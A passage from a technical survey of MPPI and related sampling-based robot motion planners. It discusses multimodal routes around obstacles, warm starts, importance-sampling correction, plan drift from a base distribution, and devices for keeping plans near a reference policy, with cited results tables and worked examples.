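If 999 candidates pass a post on one side at equal cost and one candidate finds a better route on the other side, the new route gets half of the weight only when its cost is lower by $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ times the temperature. If the difference is smaller, the other candidates outweigh it. If it is somewhat larger, the weighted average of the two safe routes runs into the post.

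This bad average is often temporary. If the plan passes 0.10 meters to the right of the middle, the next batch contains many candidates on each side. The left-hand ones have lower cost and receive most of the weight, so the plan completes its switch one step later. By then the robot has executed only one action from a colliding plan, which does little harm 16 steps from the post but may be disastrous just before reaching it.

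*Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2023) traces the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. MPPI fits a Gaussian $q$ to the target distribution $q^*$ by minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, q)$. This divergence averages over $q^*$, so $q$ has to cover both routes and puts its center between them. Minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$ instead penalizes $q$ for covering the post, where $q^*$ has almost no probability, and so favors a Gaussian on one side. The paper's method moves a set of guide sequences toward one peak of $q^*$ and then steers MPPI to that peak. This avoids the colliding average but still commits the planner to a single route.

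### When staying is an advantage

If both routes are equally good, a planner should usually pick one and keep to it. In the post example, a cold-started MPPI planner would start every step from a plan that goes straight ahead. Each new plan would lean about 10 centimeters left or right at random, so the first actions of successive plans would partly cancel. The robot would settle on a side only after it had drifted far enough to one side for that side to dominate the samples, which would leave fewer steps for the swerve.

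Lee and colleagues make persistence an explicit rule. They build on an existing controller that fixes a passing side for each of up to four nearby obstacles, solves a separate optimization for each of the sixteen combinations, and compares the costs. The controller keeps its previous combination unless another has a cost that is lower by more than 20% of the average of the two costs (or by more than 0.2, if that average is below 1). For example, if the lowest cost is 10, the controller keeps the previous combination as long as its cost is no more than about 12.2.

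A warm start also resists switching, but nobody chooses the margin. In the post example, that margin depends on the noise, the temperature, the number of candidates and the distance to the post. Comparing the routes first and then applying a margin lets the designer choose how much better the other route must be before the robot switches.

### Searching around several plans

The most direct remedy is to carry several plans. *Multi-start MPPI* runs an independent MPPI search around each of several centers and executes the plan from the best one. CBO-MPPI also keeps several centers, but in every round except the last it moves them all toward a consensus, which is a weighted average of the centers that favors those with low $F$. It also adds noise to each center in proportion to its distance from the consensus, so a center in a poor local optimum keeps moving as long as the consensus lies elsewhere.

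Inoue and colleagues compared both planners with ordinary MPPI and with *consensus-based MPC*, which treats each candidate as a center, scores it with a single rollout and executes the one with the lowest cost. All four planners had the same number of rollouts per control step. The table gives the median cost of the actual run over 100 trials.

| Task | Temperature | MPPI | Multi-start MPPI | Consensus-based MPC | CBO-MPPI |
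|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two obstacles | 15 | 135 | 163 | 125 | 130 |
| Gap between two obstacles | 300 | 151 | 372 | 125 | 152 |
| Many obstacles | 15 | 243 | 596 | 239 | 251 |
| Many obstacles | 3,000 | 265 | 1,471 | 239 | 457 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 1 | 554 | 688 | 549 | 558 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 10 | 757 | 744 | 549 | 562 |
| Three-link arm | 3 | 273 | 185 | 190 | 205 |
| Three-link arm | 300 | 694 | 333 | 190 | 289 |

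Independent starts helped greatly with the arm and hurt in both obstacle courses. They may have hurt because the best center can change from step to step, which brings back the dithering that a single carried plan avoids, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. Consensus-based MPC had the lowest cost in seven of the eight rows, but it also passed much closer to obstacles. In the cluttered course its median clearance was 0.08, compared with 0.46 for CBO-MPPI at the high temperature. With the arm, the figures were 0.003 and 0.13.

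The linked centers helped most over long horizons. At the longest horizons tested, CBO-MPPI succeeded in 17 of 20 runs through the gap and 16 of 20 pendulum runs, while multi-start MPPI succeeded in 11 and 1. At short horizons, multi-start MPPI could match or beat CBO-MPPI.

These searches take a lot of computation. The obstacle and arm tasks used 131,072 rollouts per control step, over a hundred times the batch in the post example. Ordinary MPPI also ran all its rollouts in one round, while the multi-center planners divided theirs among several, so the comparison reflects repeated rounds as well as the number of plans.

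*Stein Variational Model Predictive Control* (2020) treats planning as inference over many possible solutions and represents them with a set of control sequences, called particles. Each particle moves toward good solutions, while a repulsive term keeps the particles from collapsing onto one another. *Dual Online Stein Variational Inference for Control and Dynamics* (2021), which extends the method to uncertain models, describes this representation as particularly suitable for target distributions with several peaks. A smaller change to MPPI is to replace its single Gaussian with a mixture of two, one for each route. The derivation in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* allows any family of distributions that the planner can sample from and refit to weighted candidates.

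### Adding candidates from outside the current basin

A planner can also keep one plan and add a few candidates not drawn from the noise around it. Mathisen and colleagues add *motion primitives*, ready-made control sequences for movements such as a climb or a sharp turn. They computed 27 for a quadcopter by solving for a flight toward each point in a 3×3×3 grid of target offsets. At every control step, the planner scores the primitives along with the noisy candidates and averages them all with the same weights.

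In simulation, the quadcopter flew for 5 seconds through a field of 300 randomly placed pillars. Over 100 runs, adding the primitives to MPPI raised the mean distance flown from 48.0 to 66.6 meters and reduced the standard deviation from 18.0 to 12.6 meters. MPPI alone collided once and the extended planner never did, but a difference of one collision in 100 runs is weak evidence about safety.

In a second test, the quadcopter flew toward a wall at 10 to 12 meters per second, and the planner had no information about the wall until the quadcopter was 5 meters away. With ordinary MPPI it crashed, because the size of the noise limits how far the plan can move in each update. A suitable primitive supplied the evasive maneuver at once.

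*Biased-MPPI* (2024) generalizes the idea by taking candidates from any number of other controllers, classical or learned. In its experiments, an inverted pendulum swung up faster and vehicles found safer paths among other agents, with fewer samples than standard MPPI. But the added candidates also bias the result. For instance, vehicles could move more slowly than necessary when the planner sampled braking and slow-driving maneuvers. Mathisen and colleagues likewise warn that too many primitives can pull the average toward mediocre plans.

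### Removing the trap from the cost

Sometimes the cost function itself creates the local minimum, and a better search around the plan won't fix it. A robot that minimizes its distance to a goal behind a wide wall may drive up to the wall and stop, because every way around first takes it farther from the goal. Fuke, Endo and colleagues (2024) add a repulsive term to the cost in *Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation*. The full cost is the distance to the goal, minus 0.75 times the distance to the point where the robot got stuck, plus a large penalty for collisions.

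They tested it in simulation with walls of three widths and 24 starting states per width. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal within 50 seconds without a collision. One version of MPPI followed a path from A*, a standard search algorithm that needs a complete map.

| Controller | Horizon (steps) | Short wall | Middle wall | Long wall | Seconds per step, long wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
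| MPPI | 50 | 100% | 67% | 21% | 0.045 |
| MPPI | 150 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 0.133 |
| MPPI with repulsion | 50 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 0.047 |
| MPPI following an A* path | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.572 |

Tripling the horizon tripled the computing time, and the robot still failed to reach the goal in more than half of the long-wall runs. The repulsive term added almost no computing time, but it made successful paths 22 to 23% longer than those that followed A*. It also requires knowing where the trap is. Fuke and colleagues supplied the trap's position in advance, and when they supplied the wrong position, the robot failed to reach the goal.

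### Learning which routes to try

A learned model can propose routes that suit the current scene. In *Learning-Aided Warmstart of Model Predictive Control in Uncertain Fast-Changing Traffic*, Bouzidi, Yao and colleagues (2023) use a neural network to predict several possible movements for every vehicle on the road, including their own car, and treat each predicted movement of their car as a possible route. A promising route may have a high cost only because its prediction lies far from the local optimum, so the planner samples variations around each prediction and takes their weighted average before comparing costs. It then starts its gradient-based optimizer from the lowest-cost route, or from its previous plan if that has a lower cost in the new situation.

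In 100 simulated highway merges, starting the search from learned routes instead of the usual warm start raised the share of successful merges from 73% to 88% and cut collisions from 16% to 8%. Average solving time fell from 106 to 94 milliseconds. In a separate example, an obstacle suddenly crossed the car's path. The conventional planner found no solution within half a second and fell back on its old plan, which had the car accelerate into an unavoidable collision. The learned routes provided a usable starting point immediately.

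Lee and colleagues train a network to imitate their sixteen-way comparison and suggest one combination of sides. The controller solves the optimization for that suggestion and for its previous combination, then applies the same 20% rule. A wrong suggestion can therefore replace the old route only if it passes this rule after optimization. In 100 simulated runs in mixed traffic, the controller achieved 93% of the full comparison's success rate. It took 18.6 milliseconds per step on one processor thread, while the full comparison took 35.5 milliseconds on sixteen. The network needs information about the gaps between obstacles, since a neighboring obstacle can block the side that would otherwise be better. Networks without this information got stuck in front of blocked passages.

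### What it takes to cover the best plan

These remedies all try to place candidates near plans that the current search would miss. Lei, Nešić and Pu turn this requirement into a formal condition in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*. For a planner with unlimited samples, they bound the distance between its plan and the best plan by

$$R + \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,u_{\max}}{p}\; e^{-g/\lambda}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the plan and $u_{\max}$ is the largest permitted action. The analyst chooses two distances from the best plan, $R$ and a smaller $r$. The gap $g$ is the least extra cost of any plan farther than $R$ from the best plan, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary within $r$. The *coverage* $p$ is the probability that a candidate lands within $r$ of the best plan, at the state where this probability is lowest. The bound requires both $p$ and $g$ to be positive.

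A small $p$ increases the second term, and only a low temperature can compensate. If $p$ were 0.00003, as in the one-coordinate example, the temperature would have to be about a tenth of $g$ just to cancel the factor $1/p$. With finite samples, the planner would also need about 30,000 candidates to expect one near the best plan.

The theorem assumes a sampling distribution fixed in advance, but a warm-started proposal moves with the plan. To apply the theorem, $p$ would have to be the lowest coverage over every state and every plan the controller might carry. Gaussian noise restricted to the permitted actions has positive density at all of them, so this minimum is still positive if the carried plan stays within the limits, but it can be extremely small. Suppose a plan consists of thirty pushes, each limited to 10 newtons in either direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 newton.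 If the carried plan pushes fully left throughout and the best plan pushes fully right, the sampling density at the best plan is $e^{-6000}$ times the density at the carried plan.

Carrying a plan improves coverage when the plan is already in the right basin. In simulations of a four-link arm in a narrow passage, Lei, Nešić and Pu found that noise centered on the best known plan consistently gave smaller errors than the same noise centered on zero, with 500 to 50,000 samples. A good warm start also centers the noise well, but a plan stuck on the wrong side of the post does not.

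The theorem also requires a single best plan at every state it covers. If the left-hand route is best from some positions and the right-hand route from others, the two generally tie somewhere in between, and $g$ cannot be positive there. Close to a tie, $g$ is tiny, so the temperature has to be tiny too, which makes the guarantee weakest where the robot has to choose between the routes.

A planner can keep its coverage from collapsing by drawing some candidates from a fixed, broad distribution. If a tenth of the candidates come from that distribution, $p$ never falls below a tenth of the distribution's coverage, whatever plan the controller carries. This floor is very low in many dimensions. For example, if twenty actions are drawn independently and uniformly over their permitted ranges, the chance that every action lands within a given tenth of its range is $10^{-20}$.

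A few well-chosen primitives or learned routes rarely land close enough to the best plan to count toward $p$, but they can help more in practice than the theorem suggests. The theorem covers a single round of sampling. A warm-started planner can refine its plan in later rounds, so it needs only one candidate in the right basin with enough weight to move the plan there.

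## How far a carried plan can move from its base distribution

A plan's *drift* is the distance between the current proposal, or the executed action, and the base distribution, which is the controller's behavior before any scoring. If the base distribution is noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1 newton, a push of 9.4 newtons or more occurs about once in $5 \times 10^{20}$ draws. Yet in the example below, an ordinary warm-started MPPI planner with the same noise plans a push of that size after thirty rounds.

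Whether drift matters depends on what the base distribution represents. Noise around zero is usually just a convenient starting point, and a plan for a racing car, for example, doesn't need to stay close to it. If the base is noise around a tested policy, however, the designer may want the plan to stay near that policy.

### One cold round

The bounds below are short derivations from the formulas for one round, not published results. Suppose the costs of all permitted sequences lie in an interval of width $\Delta$. MPPI's target is $q^*(U) = e^{-J(U)/\lambda}\,p(U)/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{-J/\lambda}$ over the base distribution $p$. Since an average lies between the smallest and the largest value,

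$$e^{-\Delta/\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{q^*(U)}{p(U)} \;\le\; e^{\Delta/\lambda}.$$

One round of soft weighting therefore changes the probability of any outcome, such as the robot touching a wall, by at most a factor of $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. If all costs lay between 1 and 8, as in the first cart-pole table, this factor would be about 2 at a temperature of 10 and about 1,100 at a temperature of 1. The KL divergence of the target from the base is at most $\Delta/\lambda$.

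In the cross-entropy method with unlimited samples, keeping the lowest-cost fraction $\varepsilon$ of the candidates multiplies the density of each sequence kept by $1/\varepsilon$ and removes the rest. No outcome can therefore become more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely, though some may become impossible. Similarly, executing the best of $K$ candidates makes no outcome more than $K$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

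On a real machine the two limits can be very far apart. Williams and colleagues ran their car at a temperature of 12.5 with a penalty of up to 10,000 for leaving the track, so the bound for soft weighting is at least $e^{800}$. Their cross-entropy controller kept the best 20% of candidates, which gives a bound of 5. The soft-weighting bound greatly overestimates the penalty's effect. A large penalty gives off-track sequences almost no probability, but if half of the base distribution stays on the track at similar cost, each of those sequences becomes only about twice as likely.

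These limits apply to a controller that executes a sequence drawn from the reweighted distribution. MPPI instead applies the mean, and the mean of two safe routes can hit an obstacle between them. The KL bound still limits how far the mean can move. Among distributions with a given mean, a Gaussian base shifted to that mean has the smallest KL divergence from the base, equal to half the squared shift in standard deviations. One exact round therefore moves the plan by at most $\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$ standard deviations, or about 1.2 when $\Delta/\lambda = 0.7$.

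### Many rounds

Suppose each round draws its candidates from the exact reweighted distribution of the previous round. With soft weighting and the same cost throughout, the density after $k$ rounds is proportional to $e^{-kJ(U)/\lambda}\,p(U)$, the same as after a single round at temperature $\lambda/k$. The bounds compound to $e^{k\Delta/\lambda}$ for soft weighting and $\varepsilon^{-k}$ for elites. With a cost range of $\Delta = 7$ and a temperature of $\lambda = 10$, the soft-weighting bound grows from about 2 after one round to about 1.3 billion after thirty. Keeping the best tenth ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) for thirty rounds gives a bound of $10^{30}$.

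Real planners carry a Gaussian fitted to the reweighted distribution, and even the compounded bounds fail for that Gaussian. In an example with a single push, the base noise is 1 newton, the cost falls as the push to the right gets harder, and a cross-entropy planner keeps the best tenth of its samples. These elites have a mean of 1.75 newtons and a standard deviation of 0.41 newtons. The table shows how often the planner would sample a push of more than 4 newtons in the next round.

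| Next round draws from | Pushes beyond 4 newtons |
|---|---|
| The base distribution | 1 in 31,600 |
| The exact distribution of the elites | 1 in 3,160 |
| A Gaussian fitted to the elites | 1 in 42 million |
| The same Gaussian with its spread reset to 1 newton | 1 in 81 |

The fitted Gaussian makes extreme pushes rarer, but near 2.1 newtons its density is 15.5 times that of the base, already above the limit of 10. Resetting the spread to that of the base makes pushes beyond 4 newtons 390 times as likely as under the base. This ratio keeps growing for harder pushes, because the ratio between the densities of two Gaussians with the same spread and different means has no upper limit.

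The KL divergence remains finite and is a better measure here. If every round moves the mean by $m$ standard deviations in the same direction, the divergence from the base after $k$ rounds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k^2 m^2.$$

Moving a plan half a standard deviation from the base distribution gives a KL divergence of 0.125 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten such moves in the same direction give 12.5 nats, a hundred times as much, while ten in unrelated directions give 1.25 nats on average.

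If each round samples exactly from the previous round's elite distribution and keeps the best fraction $\varepsilon$, the divergence from the base after $k$ rounds is at most $k \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ nats. When the best tenth is kept, this limit is 2.3 nats after one round and 4.6 after two. The planner in the table instead resets its spread each round and shifts its mean by 1.75 newtons. Its divergence is 1.5 nats after the first round and 6.2 after the second, which exceeds the two-round limit.

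On a fixed problem, MPPI cannot keep moving its plan indefinitely. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* proves that each exact round improves its objective by an amount that grows with the square of the move. For a Gaussian of fixed spread, this means the smoothed cost $F$ falls each round by at least $\lambda/2$ times the squared move in standard deviations. Ten moves of half a standard deviation therefore require $F$ to fall by at least $1.25\,\lambda$ in total, and the plan stops moving when no improvement is left. But a receding-horizon controller faces a new cost function at every step. For example, if a vehicle climbs a steadily steepening slope, the best throttle setting keeps rising and the plan can follow it.

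### The importance-sampling correction

The density ratio in the weights of Williams and colleagues, which the plain MPPI formula omits, ties the target to the original base distribution. The plan they want is the mean of $q^*$. They cannot draw from $q^*$, so they draw from the proposal, whose density is written $\pi$ here, and multiply and divide by $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[U] = \int U\, \frac{q^*(U)}{\pi(U)}\, \pi(U)\, dU = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[w(U)\,U\big], \qquad w(U) \propto e^{-J(U)/\lambda}\, \frac{p(U)}{\pi(U)}.$$

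The ratio $p/\pi$ is the *importance-sampling correction*. It makes up for the fact that the proposal produces some sequences more often than the base distribution would. If the base is noise around zero and the proposal is the same noise around the plan $\mu$, the ratio simplifies to

$$\frac{p(U)}{\pi(U)} \propto e^{-\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} U},$$

which has the same effect as adding $\lambda\,\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}U$ to each candidate's cost. Suppose the plan is a single push of 2 newtons, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 newton, and two candidates of 1 and 3 newtons have the same cost. The proposal draws both equally often. Under the base distribution, the push of 1 newton is $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely as the push of 3, and the correction gives it 55 times the weight.

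The extra term penalizes control effort, so Williams and colleagues make $J$ depend only on the states. Vlahov, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *MPPI-Generic*, point out that the derivation does not require this, and their library accepts costs that also depend on the actions.

With the correction, the proposal's location affects only how accurately the planner estimates the target. According to Homburger and colleagues, moving the samples this way does not change the expectation. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that the update should approach the same mean from any proposal with adequate coverage. With unlimited samples, a fully corrected warm start therefore gives the same plan as a cold start. Its drift stays within the one-round limit no matter how long the controller runs, and it needs as much exploration as a cold start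 to keep an unstable machine upright.

A finite batch weakens this tie, because a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of its candidates. Suppose the plan is at 9.4 newtons when the cost suddenly becomes flat, so that the corrected target returns to zero. Of 1,000 candidates, the lowest is typically a little over 3 newtons below the plan, and the correction gives it most of the weight. The plan then needs about three rounds to return to zero. Williams and colleagues warn that insufficient sampling can make the corrected problem appear to have local optima. They therefore draw fewer than 1% of their candidates around zero. With the proper weights, these candidates do not bias the estimate, and they let the controller recover when a disturbance makes the old plan useless.

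### Correcting only in part

The full correction makes the temperature do two jobs. Lowering it sharpens the preference for cheap candidates but also lowers the charge for pushing. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues move the center of the base distribution to $\alpha\mu$, a fraction $\alpha$ of the current plan. The term added to the cost becomes

$$\gamma\,\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}U, \qquad \gamma = \lambda\,(1-\alpha).$$

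The correction applies in full at $\alpha = 0$, where the base distribution is zero-mean noise, and disappears at $\alpha = 1$, where the base distribution is the proposal itself. Williams and colleagues interpret the $\alpha = 1$ case as penalizing departures from the previous plan, which makes the motion smoother.

They ran their car with $\lambda = 12.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, so $\alpha = 0.992$ and less than 1% of the correction remained. Their steering noise had a variance of 0.0306 and the plan covered 80 steps. With the full correction, a candidate that repeated a plan with a constant steering command of 0.5 would have had an extra cost of 8,170, close to the penalty for leaving the track. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the extra cost was 65.

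Many later versions omit the correction. MPPI-Generic lets users turn it off. Vlahov and colleagues added this option because they had seen better control trajectories without the correction, for example on the same kind of car, but they give no figures for the difference. Versions without the correction in effect use the current proposal as the base distribution. *ProxPI* (2026), a paper on planners with learned starting plans, shows that the ratio then cancels.

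Without the correction, the penalty for drift starts from the latest plan, as in the online-learning account. Fazlyab and colleagues write the combined problem as

$$\min_{\pi}\;\min_{\rho}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[J(U)] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\rho$ is the reweighted distribution and the base $\pi$ is itself something to optimize. Nothing in this objective refers to the distribution that the planner began with. Fazlyab and colleagues restrict $\pi$ to a simple family, such as Gaussians with bounded covariance, because otherwise $\rho$ and $\pi$ could collapse together and end all exploration. This restriction limits the spread and not the position, so the mean can go wherever lower cost leads it.

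Dropping the correction is reasonable when the noise is centered on zero, since the original center had no special merit. When the noise is centered on a trusted policy, dropping it means the temperature no longer sets how heavily the plan is penalized for leaving the policy, only how quickly it can leave.

### One push worked through

A single push with a fixed quadratic cost shows the size of these effects. The example is invented, and its numbers come from multiplying Gaussians, as in the update that Ito and colleagues derive. The base is noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1 newton, and the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,(u - 10)^2$, so the best push is 10 newtons. The *curvature ratio* $\sigma^2 c/\lambda$ is 0.1, which makes the cost gentle compared with the noise. With unlimited samples, one round turns the plan $\mu$ into

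$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha\,\mu + 0.1 \cdot 10}{1.1}.$$

A cold round starts at zero and gives 0.91 newtons, 9% of the way to the optimum. With the full correction, every later round gives 0.91 again. With no correction ($\alpha = 1$), each round closes one eleventh of the remaining gap to the optimum. The table gives the results after thirty rounds. Its last column shows the plan's excess cost over the best push, in multiples of the temperature.

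| Planner | Push (newtons) | Share of the way | Divergence from base (nats) | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, or full correction | 0.91 | 9% | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.0 | 50% | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| No correction, narrowed spread carried over | 7.5 | 75% | 28.4 | 0.3 |
| $\alpha = 0.992$, as on the car | 8.8 | 88% | 39.1 | 0.07 |
| No correction, spread reset each round | 9.4 | 94% | 44.4 | 0.02 |

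The planner with $\alpha = 0.9$ has practically reached its fixed point after thirty rounds. At that point the pull of the cost balances the pull toward zero, and the share of the way to the optimum is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + (1 - \alpha)}.$$

The same push minimizes the cost plus $\gamma$ times the divergence from the original base, so in this example partial correction keeps the original drift penalty but reduces its weight from $\lambda$ to $\gamma$. For $\alpha = 0.992$, the fixed point is at 93%.

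The two uncorrected planners differ in the spread they sample with. Reweighting by a quadratic cost always narrows a Gaussian. A planner that carries the narrowed spread forward moves less each round, and after thirty rounds its standard deviation is 0.5 newtons. Because the reweighted distribution is exactly Gaussian here, the planner ends where a single cold round at a temperature of $\lambda/30$ would have taken it. MPPI restores the original spread before every round, so every round closes the same fraction of the remaining gap.

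The uncorrected planner with its spread reset has the lowest cost of the five. But on the first round's objective, which is the cost plus $\lambda$ times the divergence from the original base, it scores 44.4, while the cold start scores 4.5. Its plan is nearly optimal if only the cost matters, but about ten times worse than the cold start if the designer also intended to penalize divergence from the base distribution.

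Drift also saves samples. A cold planner could in principle reach 7.5 newtons in one round by lowering its temperature to $\lambda/30$, but hardly any of its candidates would then carry weight. It would need more than $10^{14}$ draws for an effective sample size of one. Drifting there over thirty rounds of 1,000 candidates takes 30,000 draws, and about 47% of the first round's draws are effective.

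### Drift that the cost does not cause

The plan moves in directions that score better, but it also moves in directions that don't affect the cost. For example, an arm with a spare joint can hold its hand still while its elbow swings, and two thrusters that face each other can both push harder without moving the vehicle. A candidate's weight doesn't depend on its position along such a direction, so the weighted average lands slightly to one side of the plan by chance. The uncorrected planner centers its next proposal there, so these errors accumulate.

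If a round is equivalent to $K_{\text{eff}}$ equally weighted candidates, its random error in each ignored direction is $1/\sqrt{K_{\text{eff}}}$ standard deviations of the noise. Errors from separate rounds are independent, so after $k$ rounds the plan is typically $\sqrt{k/K_{\text{eff}}}$ standard deviations from where it began in each such direction. This derivation is elementary, but none of the MPPI analyses cited here extends it over successive rounds.

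| Update rule | Random drift after 30 rounds (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Average of 1,000 equally weighted candidates | 0.17 |
| Weighted average worth 56 candidates | 0.73 |
| Mean of 10 elites | 1.7 |
| Adopting the single best candidate | 5.5 |

The second row describes a batch of 1,000 samples in which one round closes half of the gap in twenty other directions at once, so at most about 6% of the samples are effective. The last row applies to a planner that centers its next proposal on the best candidate. iCEM executes the best candidate but carries the mean of the elites, so its plan wanders more slowly than might be expected from its executed actions. A cold planner that executes its best candidate also makes random pushes in ignored directions, typically one standard deviation from the base, but they do not accumulate in its plan.

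Published error bounds cover single rounds. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* proves an upper limit on the error for any cost in a bounded range, but in this case the limit is far above the typical error. For thirty pushes of up to 10 newtons, 1,000 samples, 95% confidence and a flat cost, the limit is 31 newtons. The typical error with 1-newton noise is 0.17 newtons over the whole plan.

Random drift adds to the KL divergence in proportion to the number of rounds, while steady drift caused by scoring adds in proportion to the square of that number. Random drift is therefore minor when batches are large and evenly weighted. It is more troublesome when a few candidates carry all the weight, because it is unrelated to anything the designer asked for. If the cost omits the elbow's position, for example, the scores don't prevent the elbow from drifting toward a person standing nearby.

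Even a weak pull toward the base distribution limits random drift. With 1,000 evenly weighted candidates and $\alpha = 0.9$, the drift levels off at about 0.07 standard deviations. A small control-effort penalty in the cost function has a similar effect.

### How the last place limits drift

The table for the single push assumed that each action goes through exactly thirty rounds. Whether that limit holds depends on how the controller fills the empty last place after each shift. If it appends the base distribution's mean, which is zero here, every action starts at that mean and has at most $H$ rounds to move away from it. If it repeats the last action, the new action starts at that action's current value and so keeps the movement accumulated over all earlier rounds.

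The difference is easy to see in the static example with a three-step horizon, where each push in the plan has its own copy of the same cost, there is no correction, and the spread is reset.

| Push applied | Share of the way, last place filled with zero | Share of the way, last action repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9% | 9% |
| 3rd | 25% | 25% |
| 10th | 25% | 61% |
| 30th | 25% | 94% |

With the zero fill, the controller settles at 25% however long it runs. With the repeated action, it approaches 100%, as though the horizon were unlimited. iCEM repeats its last action, so its mean has no such limit. Williams and colleagues append zeros in their car controller.

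When the horizon is long, a zero fill only weakly limits how far the plan can move. In this example, eighty uncorrected rounds, the number the car's planner has, would cover more than 99.9% of the way. The horizon would hold the plan back only if the cost were much flatter. For example, at a curvature ratio of 0.001, eighty rounds cover 8% of the way.

Random drift depends more strongly on the fill rule. With a horizon of 30 and 1,000 evenly weighted candidates, the zero fill keeps it at 0.17 standard deviations indefinitely. If the last action is repeated instead, the drift keeps growing. After ten minutes at fifty steps per second, the current action has accumulated drift over 30,000 rounds. The typical drift in a direction that doesn't affect the cost is then 5.5 standard deviations, the same as after thirty rounds of adopting the single best candidate.

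The bounds from the start of this section also stop growing when the fill comes from the base. For exact reweighting, the factor for a whole plan never exceeds $e^{H\Delta/\lambda}$, because only the last $H$ rounds scored actions that are still in the plan. For a refitted Gaussian with a fixed spread and unlimited samples, each planned action stays within $H\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$ standard deviations of the base mean.

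Filling the last place in the plan with a policy's action works the same way if the base distribution is also centered on that action. Each new action starts at what the policy would do in the predicted final state and has $H$ rounds to depart from it. But that state depends on the earlier actions, which may already have departed. The planner also scores each new action together with its older neighbors, so a plan that passes the post on the right draws the new actions to the right too. Limiting how far each action departs doesn't limit where the robot ends up. Even if every push stays within a quarter of the way to the optimum, the robot can, over enough steps, reach a part of the room that it would almost never reach under the base distribution.

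## Ways to keep a carried plan near a reference

Sometimes the base distribution describes behavior worth keeping, such as a policy trained over thousands of laps, a human operator's demonstration, or a regulator with a long record on the same machine. Call this behavior the *reference*. A planner can improve on it, but a warm-started planner without the importance-sampling correction soon loses all connection to it. A designer can hold the plan closer in several ways:

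- restart every control step from the reference's own action sequence,
- carry the plan but draw some of the candidates from the reference,
- fill the last place after each shift with the reference's action,
- add a penalty to the cost for distance from the reference,
- cap how far the plan may move.

### One push under each device

The table compares how strongly each device restrains a plan in the single-push example from the previous section. It lists the push the planner applies at the thirtieth control step. The reference push is zero newtons, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 newton, and the planner's cost is lowest at 10 newtons, with a curvature ratio of 0.1. The planner runs one round per control step with unlimited samples, resets its spread and omits the correction. Except where noted, it repeats the last action after each shift.

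The last two columns give the excess cost over the best push, in multiples of the temperature. One is for the case where the planner's cost is right, and the other is for the case where model error has made that cost wrong and the best push is actually 2 newtons.

| Device | Push (newtons) | Divergence from reference (nats) | Excess cost, best push 10 | Excess cost, best push 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
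| None | 9.4 | 44 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Restart from the reference | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| 5% of candidates from the reference | 9.4 | 44 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| Last place from the reference, horizon 30 | 9.4 | 44 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Last place from the reference, horizon 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| Penalty of 0.1 temperatures per nat | 5.0 | 12 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| Cap of 0.5 newtons from the previous plan | 9.3 | 43 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
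| Cap of 0.5 newtons from the reference | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.11 |

A cap on divergence from the previous plan and a cap on divergence from the reference allow the same move in the first round, half a standard deviation or 0.125 nats. Without a cap, each round would move the plan $\mu$ by $(10-\mu)/11$ newtons, which is 0.91 at the start. The cap from the previous plan therefore limits the first nine rounds, which bring the plan to 4.5 newtons. After that, the uncapped moves are within the cap, and the plan reaches 9.3 newtons after thirty rounds. Its divergence from the reference is then over 340 times what the cap permits in one round. In general, a cap of $\delta$ nats from the previous plan permits a divergence of $k^2\delta$ nats from the reference after $k$ rounds in the same direction, while a cap of $\delta$ nats from the reference permits only $\delta$ nats however long the controller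 runs.

Filling the last position of the shifted plan from the reference limits each action's divergence from the reference to $H^2\delta$ nats, because each action goes through only $H$ rounds. With $\delta = 0.125$, the limit is 1.1 nats for a horizon of 3 and 112 nats for a horizon of 30.

Even a cap on divergence from the reference limits only one action at a time. If the controller and the reference add noise from the same distribution to every executed push, the divergence between their whole runs is the expected sum of the per-step divergences. At 0.125 nats per step, a run of 1,000 steps can diverge by 125 nats. To keep the whole run within 10 nats, a designer can cap each step at 0.01 nats, which allows each push to differ from the reference's by about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise.

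The penalty balances lower cost against staying near the reference, but it sets no hard limit on how far the push can move. If the cost were a hundred times as steep, the push would go 99% of the way to the optimum under the same penalty.

Reference candidates let the planner return to the reference, but they don't limit how far the plan can drift from it, because they have little influence when their cost is high relative to the other candidates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates come from the reference. If all candidates have the same cost, those 50 carry 5% of the weight and pull the plan 5% of the way back in each round. If their cost is higher than the others' by three times the temperature, their weight falls to 0.3%. If something makes the carried plan useless, so that their cost is lower by the same amount, their weight rises to 51%.

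### Restarting from a policy

*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) restarts from the reference at every step and also penalizes distance from it. The method is designed to adapt a trained policy to a new requirement, such as sparing a weak joint, without retraining the policy or knowing the reward it was trained on.

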